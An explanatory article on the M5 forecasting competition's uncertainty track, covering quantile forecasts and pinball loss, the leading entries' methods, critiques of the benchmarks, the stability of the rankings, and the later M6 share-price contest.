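Suppose a product sells an average of 2.5 units a day, and customers buy it one at a time and independently, so daily sales follow a Poisson distribution. If the shop starts each day with three units, the average rounded up, it runs short on 24% of days, compared with only 1.4% if it starts with six. A second product has the same average but twice the variance, perhaps because some customers buy several at once. With six units of stock, the shop runs short on 6% of days, and it needs eight to bring that below 2.5%. A perfect forecast of average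 sales would be the same for both products.

In *Number One at the SKU Level in the M5 Forecasting Competition*, a lecture for the supply-chain software company Lokad, Vermorel argues that the costs of holding stock come mostly from extremes in demand. Unexpectedly high demand empties the shelves, and unexpectedly low demand leaves unsold goods to write off. According to *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, Fry and Brundage, Google forecasters who had commented on the M4, also wanted more attention to the upper end of the range of possible outcomes.

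In their 2018 critique, Makridakis and colleagues identified uncertainty as a gap in machine-learning research. ARIMA and exponential smoothing models usually assume a distribution for their errors, so a formula can turn each forecast into a range. The networks and trees in the 2018 test produced a single number for each month, with no estimate of how far off it might be. Some other neural networks forecast whole distributions, but Januschowski and colleagues acknowledge that boosted trees don't readily do so.

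### The nine quantiles

A quantile is a value that sales have a given probability of not exceeding. The 97.5% quantile is six units for the first product above and eight for the second. Entrants had to forecast nine quantiles, which Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (*The M5 uncertainty competition*, 2022) considered enough to describe the whole distribution. One was the median, or 50% quantile, and the other eight marked the ends of four ranges.

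| Range that should contain actual sales | Lower quantile | Upper quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 25% | 75% |
| 67% of the time | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| 95% of the time | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 99% of the time | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Like medians, other quantiles don't add up across products. Suppose 100 products each sell 10 units a day on average, with independent, normally distributed variation and a standard deviation of 3. Each has a 97.5% quantile of about 15.88 units, and these sum to about 1,588. But good days for some products offset bad days for others, so the 97.5% quantile of total sales is only about 1,059. Entrants therefore had to submit quantiles for all twelve levels of the hierarchy. With 42,840 series, nine quantiles and 28 days, each full entry contained about 10.8 million numbers.

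### Pinball loss and the WSPL

Nobody can observe the true quantile, only the sales that occur. Pinball loss scores a quantile forecast Q against actual sales Y. If u is the quantile's probability, such as 0.975, the loss is:

u × (Y − Q) if Y is at least Q

(1 − u) × (Q − Y) if Y is below Q

Suppose the forecast of the 97.5% quantile is 6 units. If sales are 10, the loss is 0.975 × 4 = 3.9. If sales are 2, the forecast is also off by 4 units, but the loss is only 0.025 × 4 = 0.1. A shop would have the same pattern of costs if it stocked the forecast quantity and lost 39 times as much money on each unit it was short as on each unsold unit.

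The average loss is lowest when Q is the true quantile. For the first product above, sales are at least six units on 4.2% of days. Raising the forecast from 5 to 6 reduces the loss by 0.975 on those days and increases it by 0.025 on the others. Averaged over all days, the reduction is 0.041 and the increase is 0.024, so the average loss falls by 0.017. Sales reach seven units on only 1.4% of days, so raising the forecast from 6 to 7 would increase the average loss. For the median, u is 0.5 and pinball loss is half the absolute error.

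The organisers scaled the loss in the same way as MASE, with m = 1. The scaled pinball loss of one series at one quantile is:

SPL(u) = [(1 / h) × Σ pinball loss] / [(1 / (n − 1)) × Σ |Y_t − Y_{t−1}|]

If the two days in the example were the whole horizon, the average loss would be 2. For a product whose sales had changed by 2.5 units a day on average, the SPL would be 0.8. The final score, the WSPL, averages over the nine quantiles and then weights the series:

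WSPL = Σ w_i × (1 / 9) × Σ SPL_i(u_j)

The weights w_i are the same as in the accuracy track, and lower scores are better.

### The winner's margin

The uncertainty track had 909 teams, according to *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021), which describes the sixth-placed entry. The winner scored 0.154, the runner-up 0.159 and the sixth-placed entry 0.162.

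*M5 Competition Uncertainty* (Ziel, 2021) identifies ARIMA as the best of the organisers' six benchmarks. De Rezende and colleagues report their entry's percentage gain over each benchmark, so we can calculate that ARIMA scored about 0.205 and exponential smoothing about 0.206. The winner therefore beat ARIMA by about 25%, similar to the 22.4% margin over the best benchmark in the accuracy track. The sixth-placed entry beat ARIMA by 21%.

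The gains of the sixth-placed entry varied widely by level.

| Level | WSPL, sixth-placed entry | Gain over ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.081 | 49% |
| State | 0.097 | 34% |
| Store | 0.119 | 27% |
| Category | 0.102 | 31% |
| Department | 0.121 | 28% |
| State and category | 0.120 | 29% |
| State and department | 0.142 | 30% |
| Store and category | 0.141 | 21% |
| Store and department | 0.175 | 13% |
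| Product | 0.304 | 6% |
| Product and state | 0.274 | 8% |
| Product and store | 0.264 | 13% |

As in the accuracy track, the largest gain was on total sales. But the gain at product-store level was 13%, while the accuracy winner beat exponential smoothing by only 3% at that level. The two scores measure different things, and a benchmark can forecast a product's mean sales well but still get the distribution wrong.

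### The tails and the middle

| Quantile | WSPL, sixth-placed entry | Gain over ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.020 | 5% |
| 2.5% | 0.056 | 22% |
| 16.5% | 0.201 | 28% |
| 25% | 0.256 | 27% |
| 50% | 0.332 | 22% |
| 75% | 0.283 | 17% |
| 83.5% | 0.229 | 14% |
| 97.5% | 0.061 | 13% |
| 99.5% | 0.017 | 23% |

The gain was smallest at the 0.5% quantile, where forecasts for individual products had little room to improve. Most products have many days without sales, so their lowest quantiles are zero. At product-store level, the winner's scores at the 0.5% and 2.5% quantiles, as calculated by Januschowski and colleagues, are almost identical to those from forecasting zero for every product.

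At the same level, the winner's lead over the other top-five entries was largest in the two tails. The winner beat the best of them by 12% at the 0.5% quantile, 9% at 2.5%, about 1% at 75%, 5% at 97.5% and 11% at 99.5%. The runner-up was slightly better at the median. The lead in the upper tail is more useful for setting stock levels.

However, the tails had little influence on the ranking. Forecasts of extreme quantiles usually miss in the direction that is penalized lightly, so their losses are small. The four outermost quantiles made up only 11% of the sixth-placed entry's total score, so improving all four by 10% would have lowered its WSPL by about 1%. When Makridakis and colleagues reviewed their predictions about the M5, they concluded that simple local methods may still be competitive in the tails and on very detailed data.

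### How the winners guarded against overfitting

Lainder and Wolfinger (2022), in *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees*, describe the techniques behind the winning entry. They warn that boosted trees and deep neural networks are prone to overfitting in time series forecasting because they capture complicated relationships so well. To counter this, they used data augmentation, parameter tuning and careful cross-validation. According to Lokad, the team used LightGBM on "range-augmented" data, without prices or any outside information.

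Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training data. For example, a forecaster could multiply a product's past sales and the target by 1.3, which keeps the same pattern at a higher sales level. This can help regression trees in particular, because they can't extrapolate. Copies at other sales levels also make it harder for a tree to learn rules that fit only one product's exact figures.

Lainder and Wolfinger list purged k-fold cross-validation among their subjects. This method divides the history into k consecutive blocks and tests the model on each block after training it on the others, including later ones. Suppose the test block covers days 1,001 to 1,028, and one input is average sales over the previous 28 days. The training rows for days 1,029 to 1,056 would then contain sales from the test block, so the forecaster deletes (purges) them. Purged k-fold uses more of the data than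 rolling-origin evaluation, but the model is still trained on days after the test block, so the test may miss errors that arise when sales patterns change.

Lainder and Wolfinger report that the same techniques also won Kaggle's series of COVID-19 forecasting contests. Repeated wins on such different data make it less likely that the M5 result was luck.

### Turning point forecasts into distributions

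Ioannis Nasios and Konstantinos Vogklis came third by building their quantiles around a point forecast, as they explain in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*. They blended LightGBM models with neural networks, giving the trees three quarters of the weight for most of the horizon. Over the three past 28-day periods they used for tuning, the blend had an average WRMSSE of 0.549, compared with 0.589 for the best single group of models. The trees alone did better in the latest period, but the blend was clearly better in the other two. Combining models raised the team's position on the uncertainty leaderboard by almost 90 places.

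Nasios and Vogklis used the blended forecast as the median and multiplied it by a fixed factor for each level and quantile. For the 97.5% quantile, the factor was 1.078 for total sales and 3.548 for a product in one store, so a forecast of 2 units for such a product gave a quantile of 7.1 units. At this level, however, that figure received only 20% of the weight in the final quantile. The other 80% came from quantiles of the product's own past sales, a simple local method. This correction moved the team into a prizewinning place.

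The blended models forecast means, which are higher than medians for most products. The correction left the median unchanged. At product-store level, the team's loss was 7% higher than the winner's at the median, compared with 1% higher at the 75% quantile.

Nasios and Vogklis also chose the factors on only one 28-day period, which increases the risk of overfitting. According to their description, the training data included nearly all of those days. If this isn't a misprint, the resulting ranges would tend to be too narrow, because the models were tested mostly on data used to train them.

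Other entrants used the errors of past forecasts to estimate the range around new ones, or trained LightGBM directly on pinball loss. Under pinball loss at the 97.5% quantile, each tree fits 0.975 where the current forecast is too low and −0.025 where it is too high. The forecasts therefore rise until only about 2.5% of the training observations lie above them. This method requires training a separate model for each quantile.

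After the competition, Januschowski and colleagues turned the accuracy winner's point forecasts into distributions. They grouped training observations that had received similar forecasts and took the quantiles of actual sales within each group. If the model had forecast about 2.5 units on 1,000 past occasions, and sales had been 7 or fewer on 975 of them, 7 would be the 97.5% quantile for the next forecast of 2.5. At product-store level, the method's average loss was 0.356, against 0.336 for the uncertainty winner and 0.361 for the fifth-placed entry. It did worst in the upper tail, where its loss at the 99.5% quantile was 57% higher than the winner's.

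### The statistical model that won at product level

De Rezende and colleagues, a team from Lokad, deliberately avoided machine learning. Their model assumes that a product's daily sales follow a negative binomial distribution, which, like the Poisson, allows only whole numbers from zero upward. Its variance can exceed its mean by any amount, so it can describe the second product in the stock example, which a Poisson distribution cannot.

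The mean for each day is the product's current level times a calendar multiplier. After each day, exponential smoothing updates the level using that day's sales divided by the multiplier, much as in Smyl's M4 entry.

If the level is 2 and Saturday's multiplier is 1.5, mean sales for Saturday are 3. The program draws a random number from a negative binomial distribution with that mean, say 6. With α = 0.1, the new level is 0.1 × 6/1.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2, which the program uses for Sunday. It simulates all 28 days 10,000 times, then calculates each day's quantiles from the simulated sales.

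The model estimates α, the level and the spread from each product's own sales in one store. It takes the calendar multipliers from the combined sales of a department in that store, because one product's sales are too noisy to show, for example, the effect of the 23rd of the month. The model is therefore not purely local, although the team used no machine learning.

To forecast a product's sales across several stores, the team added up the simulations for each store as if the stores were independent. If a heatwave raises ice cream sales everywhere at once, the true range is wider than this method gives. That may be one reason the entry's gains over ARIMA were smaller at the product and product-state levels than at the product-store level.

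### Kolassa's objection to the benchmarks

In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) objected that the organisers had calculated the benchmarks' quantiles from a normal distribution, which makes no sense for small counts. For example, a product that sells one unit on three days out of ten and none on the other seven has mean daily sales of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.46. The normal formula puts its 2.5% quantile at −0.6 units and its 97.5% quantile at 1.2, although daily sales are always zero or one.

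The winners' margins over the official benchmarks might mean little if those benchmarks were badly chosen, so Kolassa scored six other benchmarks on the M5 data. Two used quantiles of each series' past sales, one from all days and the other from only the same day of the week. The other four fitted standard count distributions to each series, two of them with an extra allowance for zeros.

| Benchmark | Average WSPL | Total sales | Product and store |
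|---|---|---|---|
| Past sales, same weekday | 0.428 | 0.507 | 0.310 |
| Past sales, all days | 0.443 | 0.501 | 0.312 |
| Poisson with extra zeros | 0.798 | 1.074 | 0.327 |
| Poisson | 0.813 | 1.074 | 0.360 |
| Negative binomial with extra zeros | 1.236 | 3.034 | 0.312 |
| Negative binomial or similar | 1.872 | 3.034 | 0.349 |

The two simplest benchmarks did best on average. At product-store level, Kolassa considered the new benchmarks competitive with the top 50 entries, but to his surprise ARIMA appeared to be better even there. ARIMA's score at that level was about 0.303, calculated from the gains that de Rezende and colleagues report, while the best of Kolassa's benchmarks scored 0.310. Over all levels, the winner scored 0.154, which was 64% below the weekday benchmark's 0.428. Replacing the official benchmarks with Kolassa's would therefore have widened the winner's margin, and Kolassa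 concluded that the competition's results hold.

Kolassa suggested that following changes in sales over time, as ARIMA does, may matter more than modelling sales as whole numbers. His benchmarks modelled whole numbers but gave a sale in 2011 the same weight as one from the previous week. A fairer test of his objection would use a statistical model that does both. De Rezende and colleagues' model does, and it beat ARIMA by 13% at product-store level.

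In a second example, Ziel sorted the products into 100 groups and fitted linear models with count distributions to two years of data. The inputs were recent sales, weekdays, products and stores, but not prices or holidays. With a negative binomial distribution, the models beat ARIMA by 8.4% at product-store level. Choosing the best-suited distribution for each group raised the gain to 10.5%, close to the roughly 12% he reports for the best M5 entries.

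Ziel argues that boosted trees handle the spread of sales poorly because their usual loss functions let the inputs change the mean but not the dispersion. His results only weakly support this. A plain Poisson model, which has no separate dispersion parameter, beat ARIMA by 8.1%, almost as much as the negative binomial model did.

A well-chosen statistical model could therefore match the best machine learning for individual products in individual stores. The objection to the normal distribution is weaker at the higher levels, which carried three quarters of the weight, because sales there run to hundreds or thousands of units a day and negative or fractional quantiles are no longer a problem.

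## Was the M5 gain due to machine learning, to the data or to luck?

YeonJun In's winning entry differed from ES_bu in several ways at once. It used prices and the calendar, it was trained on many series together, and its trees could fit nonlinear relationships. It also won on a single 28-day period in a field of 5,507 teams, so luck may have contributed.

### What the explanatory variables added

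Two pairs of benchmarks give a rough estimate of how much the additional data improved accuracy. Makridakis and colleagues forecast total sales with exponential smoothing and with ARIMA, then repeated both forecasts with explanatory variables for SNAP days and special events. The variables lowered the WRMSSE of exponential smoothing by 6%, from 0.720 to 0.679, and that of ARIMA by 13%, from 0.796 to 0.691.

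For exponential smoothing, the gain was 26% on total sales, 3% on departments within stores, and practically zero at the three product levels. These benchmarks work top-down, so a SNAP day raises the forecast for soap by the same percentage as the forecast for bread, although SNAP benefits pay only for food. A model that applied the calendar to each product separately might gain more.

ES_bu, which works bottom-up and has no explanatory variables, scored 0.671, slightly better than either improved benchmark. If explanatory variables had improved ES_bu by the same 6% or 13%, it would have scored 0.633 or 0.583. The winner's 0.520 is 18% better than the first figure and 11% better than the second. By this estimate, explanatory variables account for between a quarter and three fifths of the winner's lead over ES_bu. Makridakis and colleagues think the rest probably came from pooling and non-linearity,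 but it also includes the effects of using prices, the Tweedie loss and averaging six forecasts.

The estimate assumes that the variables would have helped ES_bu as much as they helped the top-down methods, and nobody tested that. In a related test, Ma and Fildes fitted a lasso regression, a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, for each product in each store. They used the price, weekday, month and special events as inputs, but not recent sales. These regressions scored 0.669 in the M5's test period, level with ES_bu. Prices and the calendar were therefore about as useful as recent sales, but the test doesn't show how much a local model would gain from using both.

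### Why nobody can separate pooling from non-linearity

The table compares methods by which of the three advantages they had. All the scores are for the M5's final test period.

| Method | Explanatory variables | Trained across series | Network or trees | WRMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES_bu | No | No | No | 0.671 |
| Lasso regressions | Yes | No | No | 0.669 |
| Local perceptron | No | No | Yes | 0.977 |
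| Global perceptron | No | Yes | Yes | 0.961 |
| Local random forest | No | No | Yes | 1.010 |
| Global random forest | No | Yes | Yes | 1.065 |
| One direct LightGBM model | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.510 |

Training across series improved the perceptron by less than 2% and made the random forest 5% worse. With or without this training, both models did far worse than ES_bu, so training across series and using a non-linear model don't guarantee good forecasts.

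But they are a poor test of pooling because they apparently missed the weekly pattern. On total sales, the global perceptron scored 0.882, close to the 0.921 of simple exponential smoothing, which has no weekly pattern. ES_bu scored 0.426. Over all levels, ES_bu beat simple exponential smoothing by about twice as much as the winner beat ES_bu. Makridakis and colleagues conclude that capturing seasonality mattered more than anything else.

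The LightGBM model in the last row, which Ma and Fildes trained on all 30,490 product-store series, had all three advantages and beat the lasso regressions by 24%. To estimate how much each advantage contributed, we would need a pooled linear model with prices and holidays, and boosted trees with the same inputs trained on one series at a time. Neither appears among the M5 entries and benchmarks for which details are available. The closest evidence is Zhao and Abolghasemi's later comparison, which used LightGBM throughout and varied only the pooling. Full pooling improved forecasts of total sales but not of store sales.

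*Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods* (Bojer, 2022) lists 13 components of a typical machine-learning entry, from the treatment of outliers to the final adjustment of the forecasts. Pooling and the choice of algorithm are only two of them. Contestants describe their components in different terms and often leave some out. Bojer also notes that the same algorithm beat the statistical benchmarks by a wide margin in some entries and lost to them in others, so an entry's use of LightGBM doesn't explain its score.

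Bojer recommends ablation tests, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a working entry at a time and measure how much accuracy drops. These tests would be informative, but they might not divide the gain into shares that add up to 100%. If pooling helps mainly by letting a model learn the effects of holidays, removing either the pooling or the holiday data would lose much the same gain, and we would count it twice.

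### Different weeks, different rankings

Ma and Fildes also checked whether the M5's results depended on the test period. They ran several methods, including the winner's code, on five consecutive 28-day periods, the last of which was the M5's. The table shows the WRMSSE over all levels.

| Test period in 2016 | One recursive LightGBM model | One direct LightGBM model | Winner's average of six forecasts | Lasso regressions |
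|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1–28 | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.617 | 0.852 |
| February 29 – March 27 | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.632 | 0.706 |
| March 28 – April 24 | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.518 | 0.592 |
| April 25 – May 22 (leaderboard) | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.634 | 0.661 |
| May 23 – June 19 (final) | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.518 | 0.669 |

The winning method scored 0.518 in the final period but 0.617 or worse in three of the other four. A single direct LightGBM model would have won the M5, but in the leaderboard period it was barely better than the lasso regressions. Masanori Miyahara's fourth-placed entry, also a direct method, had scored between 0.509 and 0.656 in the team's own tests on the earlier periods. According to Ma and Fildes, the team was very surprised to finish fourth.

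The leaderboard could therefore mislead a careful team. Among the winner's component models, the recursive models trained per store scored 0.474 in the leaderboard period, and the direct ones scored 0.773. In the final period, the recursive models scored 0.667, hardly better than ES_bu, and the direct ones scored 0.525. A team that had built both and trusted the leaderboard would have entered the worse forecast. Reversals like this may help explain why 672 teams submitted a forecast better than ES_bu's but only 415 chose such a forecast for the final ranking.

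Ma and Fildes trace the instability to the way errors on individual products add up. If e_i is the forecast error on series i, and the forecasts are right on average, the expected squared error of the total is

Σ Var(e_i) + 2 × Σ Cov(e_i, e_j)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of series. Training on individual products reduces the first sum and ignores the second. Suppose all 30,490 errors have the same variance, and the correlation between any two is only 0.001. The second sum is then about 30 times as large as the first, and the typical error of the total is 5.6 times what it would be with independent errors. A spell of bad weather that slightly lowers sales of most products can produce a correlation of this size, and another month may have no such spell.

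One remedy is to forecast at a middle level. Ma and Fildes trained a LightGBM model on 70 sales series, one for each department in each store, and divided its forecasts among the products by their recent shares. Its average score over the five periods was 0.563, compared with 0.584 for the winner's method, and its scores varied less.

At the product-store level, the results hardly depended on the period. The recursive model beat the direct one in all five periods, and both beat the lasso regressions, the recursive model by 9% to 11%. But the lasso regressions are a weak benchmark at this level. In the final period, the recursive model beat ES_bu by only 5%.

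### How stable was the ranking?

Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery". Hewamalage and colleagues measured how much the ranking depended on luck. They split the product-store series at random into two halves of 15,245, summed the series within each half to form the higher levels, and ranked the leading M5 entries on each half. They then averaged the correlation between the two rankings over 76 such splits. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means there is no relationship between them.

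The average correlation was 0.29 for the top five entries and 0.56 for the top 50. The correlation would be 0.3 if five entries finished in the order A, B, C, D, E on one half of the products and B, D, A, E, C on the other. The winner on the first half would drop to third place on the other half, and the third-placed entry would drop to last.

Rankings on any single level were more stable than the ranking on all levels combined. The correlation for the top 50 was 0.93 at the product-store level and 0.60 at the least stable level. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest that entries that do well on totals tend to do badly on products, so small changes in the data can change which entries rank higher. Weighting by dollar sales made the combined ranking less stable because it lets a few series dominate. Giving the totals less weight would have made the ranking more reliable without ignoring them.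 When only the top and bottom levels were used and total sales had 5% of the weight, the ranking of the top 50 was almost as stable as with products alone. Total sales still had about 1,500 times the weight of an average product-store series.

Hewamalage and colleagues also compared the first 14 days of the test period with the last 14. The correlation between entries' performance in the two periods was −0.14 over all levels, so entries that did better in the first two weeks tended to do slightly worse in the next two. They acknowledge that some entries may be better at short horizons, but the correlation at the product-store level was 0.74, which makes that less likely to explain the whole reversal.

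The top five entries' scores ranged only from 0.520 to 0.536, so it isn't surprising that they changed places. This instability is a good reason not to draw lessons from the difference between first and fifth place, but it matters less when comparing these entries with ES_bu, which they all beat by at least 20%.

### Multipliers

Some teams multiplied their forecasts by a constant to correct the totals, as Alan Lahoud did. Kaggle users called these constants "magic numbers". Before the test period, a team can only guess the right constant.

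Hewamalage and colleagues tested how much such a constant could affect the ranking. For each of the top 50 entries, they found the multiplier between 0 and 2 that gave the lowest error in the test period, then ranked the adjusted forecasts. At the product-store level, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one. For total sales the correlation was only 0.62, so a single well-chosen number could move an entry a long way up the ranking.

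The second- and fifth-placed entries both scaled their forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues list such adjustments among the M5's beneficial innovations, but Ma and Fildes found no consistent evidence that they helped. Matthias Anderer, who came second, adjusted his product forecasts towards a forecast of total sales by the neural network N-BEATS. In the test period, the error on total sales was 0.344 for N-BEATS and 0.186 for Anderer's finished entry. The adjustment may have moved his forecasts in the right direction, but its success can't be due to an accurate target, and some luck seems likely.

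### Risky entries and average ranks

A contest with prizes for the top five places also rewards erratic methods. Kolassa, crediting Ma and Fildes, notes that contestants care little whether they finish 20th or 50th, and a highly variable forecast at least has a chance of reaching the top ten.

Suppose a steady method has an expected score of 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an erratic one has an expected score of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If winning a prize takes a score below 0.53 and scores are normally distributed, the steady method wins one about 0.1% of the time and the erratic one about 11%. A shop would prefer the steady method, but the prizewinners will mostly be erratic methods that happened to score well that month. Kolassa thinks this kind of overfitting is probably unconscious. The M5's winner tried to avoid it by checking how much the errors varied and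 averaging two kinds of model. In Ma and Fildes's tests, the average varied less from period to period than most of its components.

The prizewinners do less well if every series counts equally. Makridakis and colleagues ranked the top 50 entries on each of the 42,840 series and averaged the ranks. The winner came 13th, the runner-up 47th, and the other three prizewinners 6th, 17th and 29th. ES_bu finished ahead of nine of the 50. In the M4, the five most accurate methods also had the five best average ranks.

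This is weak evidence of overfitting, because 99.6% of the series are at the three product levels, which had only a quarter of the weight in the WRMSSE. Makridakis and colleagues conclude that the winning teams concentrated on expensive, fast-selling products, which the scoring encouraged. An average rank also ignores the size of each difference, so a tiny lead on a slow-selling product counts as much as a large one on total sales. A retailer that mainly wants good forecasts for single products would still do better to study the entries that finished 8th, 10th and 11th, which had the best average ranks.

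### What luck can't explain

Kolassa doubts that the consistently strong results of boosted trees can "be due to overfitting alone". Hewamalage and colleagues also expect the finding that trees are effective to hold, even if the detailed ranking doesn't. All of the top 50 entries beat ES_bu by at least 14%, and most of those whose methods are known used LightGBM.

The number of good entries is less convincing than it looks, because these were the best 50 of 5,507, many teams borrowed from the same public notebooks, and all the entries were scored on the same four weeks. If those weeks happened to suit LightGBM, dozens of entries benefited at once.

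Ma and Fildes's five periods are better evidence. The winner's method beat the lasso regressions in all of them, by between 4% and 28%. Its lead was 23% in the final period, but its average score over all five was only 16% better than the regressions' average. A favourable month therefore seems to account for several percentage points of the winner's lead, but not all of it. This estimate is uncertain because the winner had used the four earlier periods for testing, which may overstate the method's accuracy there, and because nobody has published ES_bu's scores for those periods.

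### Walmart's few promotions

On individual series, the winner's advantage was modest. Kolassa calculated that the winning entry had a lower squared error than ES_bu on only 58.5% of series, and ES_bu beat all five prizewinners on 19.3%. Anderer's runner-up entry beat ES_bu on just 6.7%, which Kolassa attributes partly to its use of whole numbers only. If a product sells an average of 0.3 units a day, forecasts of 0 and 1 both have a larger expected squared error than a forecast of 0.3.

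Kolassa suspects that exponential smoothing did well because Walmart, unlike most retailers, hardly relies on promotions. Suppose a product normally sells 20 units a day and sells 100 on a day with a promotion. Exponential smoothing doesn't anticipate the promotion, and with α = 0.1 it then raises its forecast for the next day to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 units, when sales are back to 20. A model that knows the dates of past and future promotions can avoid both errors.

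The lack of promotions therefore probably made the M5 harder for machine learning to win, and machine learning's advantage could be larger at a retailer that runs many promotions. Part of any extra advantage would come from the promotion data, though, and a statistical model with the same data could gain that part too. Promotions also change constantly. Kolassa gives the example of an offer that combines discounts on one product, full-price purchases of another and a prize draw. If no past promotion resembles the new one, training on more series won't help the model predict sales during it, and someone who understands the offer has to decide how to represent it in the model's inputs.

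### When better forecasts don't change the order

Makridakis and colleagues write that small improvements in accuracy can considerably reduce stock. They acknowledge that they had no data on Walmart's costs and so couldn't convert the M5's gains into money. Kolassa objects that the studies they cite don't apply to supermarkets. One covers monthly sales of an entire pharmaceutical company, another aircraft spare parts, and the third uses values that Kolassa considers very unrealistic for retail.

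In Kolassa's experience, more accurate forecasts have surprisingly little effect on a shop's stock, partly because shops order in packs. Suppose a shop sells three units of a product in a week and can order only packs of eight. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but with either forecast, the shop orders one pack if the shelf is empty and nothing if six units are left. The orders differ only if four or five units are left.

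Kolassa looked at 929 products of a European retailer. Only 18% came in packs of one, 41% came in packs of 12, and the largest pack held 100. Kolassa also used simple benchmarks to forecast the 97.5% quantile of daily sales for the M5 series. Depending on the benchmark, between 73% and 90% of these forecasts were for six units or fewer. One pack of 12 would often be enough under several forecasts, even if they differed significantly in accuracy. This supports simulating stock, but it doesn't estimate the value of better forecasts, because the pack sizes aren't Walmart's and a full calculation would also need the delivery schedule. Kolassa expects accuracy to matter more during promotions, when a shop may need many packs.

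The M5 also scored forecasts of sales, whereas a shop deciding what to order needs to forecast demand. On a day when the shelf is empty, the most accurate M5 forecast is zero, but a shop that ordered by it would keep the shelf empty. Lokad reports that forecasting these stockouts was its team's biggest technical difficulty in the uncertainty track. Some of the skill the M5 rewarded is therefore useless for stock control.

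### Do the M5 data resemble other retailers' sales?

Theodorou and colleagues, who include all three organisers of the accuracy track, compared the M5's product-store series with 174,654 series from Corporación Favorita and 7,248 from a Greek supermarket chain. Both retailers rely on promotions. The Greek data run from April 2018 to May 2020 and so include the first COVID-19 lockdown.

Theodorou and colleagues described each series by 42 features, such as its share of days without sales, its trend and its irregularity. They then placed all the series on a two-dimensional map, with similar series close together, and divided it into a grid of 900 squares. Only 2.5% of the Favorita series and 0.4% of the Greek series fell in squares that contained no M5 series. They concluded that the differences were small and that the M5's findings can be relevant to various retailers.

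This measure can overstate the similarity, however, because one M5 series is enough to cover a square, even if thousands of Favorita series lie in it. Nearly every kind of series in the other two datasets occurs somewhere in the M5, but the proportions differ a good deal.

| Type of series | M5 | Favorita | Greek chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent: frequent gaps, steady amounts | 73% | 25% | 30% |
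| Lumpy: frequent gaps, variable amounts | 17% | 31% | 42% |
| Erratic: regular sales, variable amounts | 3% | 21% | 18% |
| Smooth: regular sales, steady amounts | 7% | 23% | 11% |

Most of the M5's products have intermittent demand, so a retailer with many erratic series can't assume the same average gain. Theodorou and colleagues also left out explanatory variables, so their comparison doesn't test Kolassa's point about promotions. All three companies sell groceries in physical shops, and the researchers acknowledge that online retailers and sellers of medicines or electronics may have different sales patterns.

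### Does every competition have a different winner?

Alroomi and colleagues note that each M competition has had a different winner, so one could argue that the success of pure machine learning in the M5 "will not happen again". They invited 73 experts who had contributed to a large review of forecasting to address this question, and 17 responded. They also interviewed seven leading forecasters.

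Most respondents did not think that machine learning's superiority in the M5 was a coincidence. They most often attributed it to the dataset, which they also gave as the reason the winner changed from one competition to the next. Some interviewees thought that luck had decided the order of the top entries. One considered first place in the M5 no better than fifth or tenth, and pointed out that the approach that finished fourth in the M4 came 47th of more than 5,000 in the M5, which suggests that skill carries over between competitions even though the winners change.

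A run of different winners is weak evidence against any kind of method. If 20 equally good methods entered five competitions and each winner was random, all five winners would be different 58% of the time. That would be true even if all 20 were boosted trees. The M competitions also used different data each time, ranging from mixed collections of mostly monthly and yearly series to daily sales at one retailer, so we wouldn't expect one method to win them all.

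The argument also depends on counting only the M competitions. Boosted trees or neural networks had already won the last four of the six Kaggle contests that Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a study of simple methods for retail forecasting, chose LightGBM as its machine-learning benchmark and noted how many contest winners had used it. Every contest will have a new winning method almost by definition if "method" means one team's exact combination of models, but boosted trees trained across series, counted as one method, have won repeatedly.

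But those repeated wins came mostly on similar problems, with daily sales or visits, many related series, and useful information about prices, holidays or reservations. They give good reason to expect boosted trees to do well again on such data, but are much weaker evidence about a few short monthly series with no explanatory variables, where pooling and calendar information would add little. Alroomi and colleagues guessed that the next winner would be a deep-learning method, which would hardly be a return to simple statistical methods.

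## Has the M5 result held in later competitions and for pretrained models?

In the next M competition, machine learning had little chance to repeat its success because teams had to forecast share prices. Global models have continued to do well on retail data. The newest global models, called pretrained forecasting models, learn from many datasets and lead the public benchmarks. But they are hard to test fairly because their training data may include the test series.

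### The M6 and share prices

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to forecast 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which hold many assets but trade like a single share. From March 2022 to early 2023, teams could submit new forecasts every four weeks, before the prices existed, so nobody could tune a model to the test data. There were twelve test periods, so luck mattered less than in the M5, which had only one.

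Teams gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100, the second-lowest fifth, and so on. They also chose how to invest. The organisers scored the forecasts with the ranked probability score:

RPS = (1 / 5) × Σ (Q_j − P_j)²

P_j is the forecast probability that the asset finishes in one of the lowest j fifths. Q_j is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over j from 1 to 5. Lower scores are better. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%, which scores 0.16 on average. A team that picked assets at random and gave each a 60% chance of finishing in the top fifth and a 10% chance for each of the other fifths would average 0.22, so confident forecasts made without knowledge score worse than the benchmark.

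Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 (23%) beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 (29%) beat an equal investment in all 100 assets, and 11 (7%) did both. None of those 11 improved on the benchmark's forecasts by more than 2.2%. Three teams beat the forecasting benchmark in all twelve periods. If each period had been a coin toss, we would expect only 0.04 such teams, so these three probably had some skill.

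That skill may not be worth much to an investor. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (2024) describes a forecasting approach that beat the benchmark largely because individual shares finish in the top and bottom fifths more often than funds do. Knowing this improves the RPS but doesn't help an investor choose which shares to buy.

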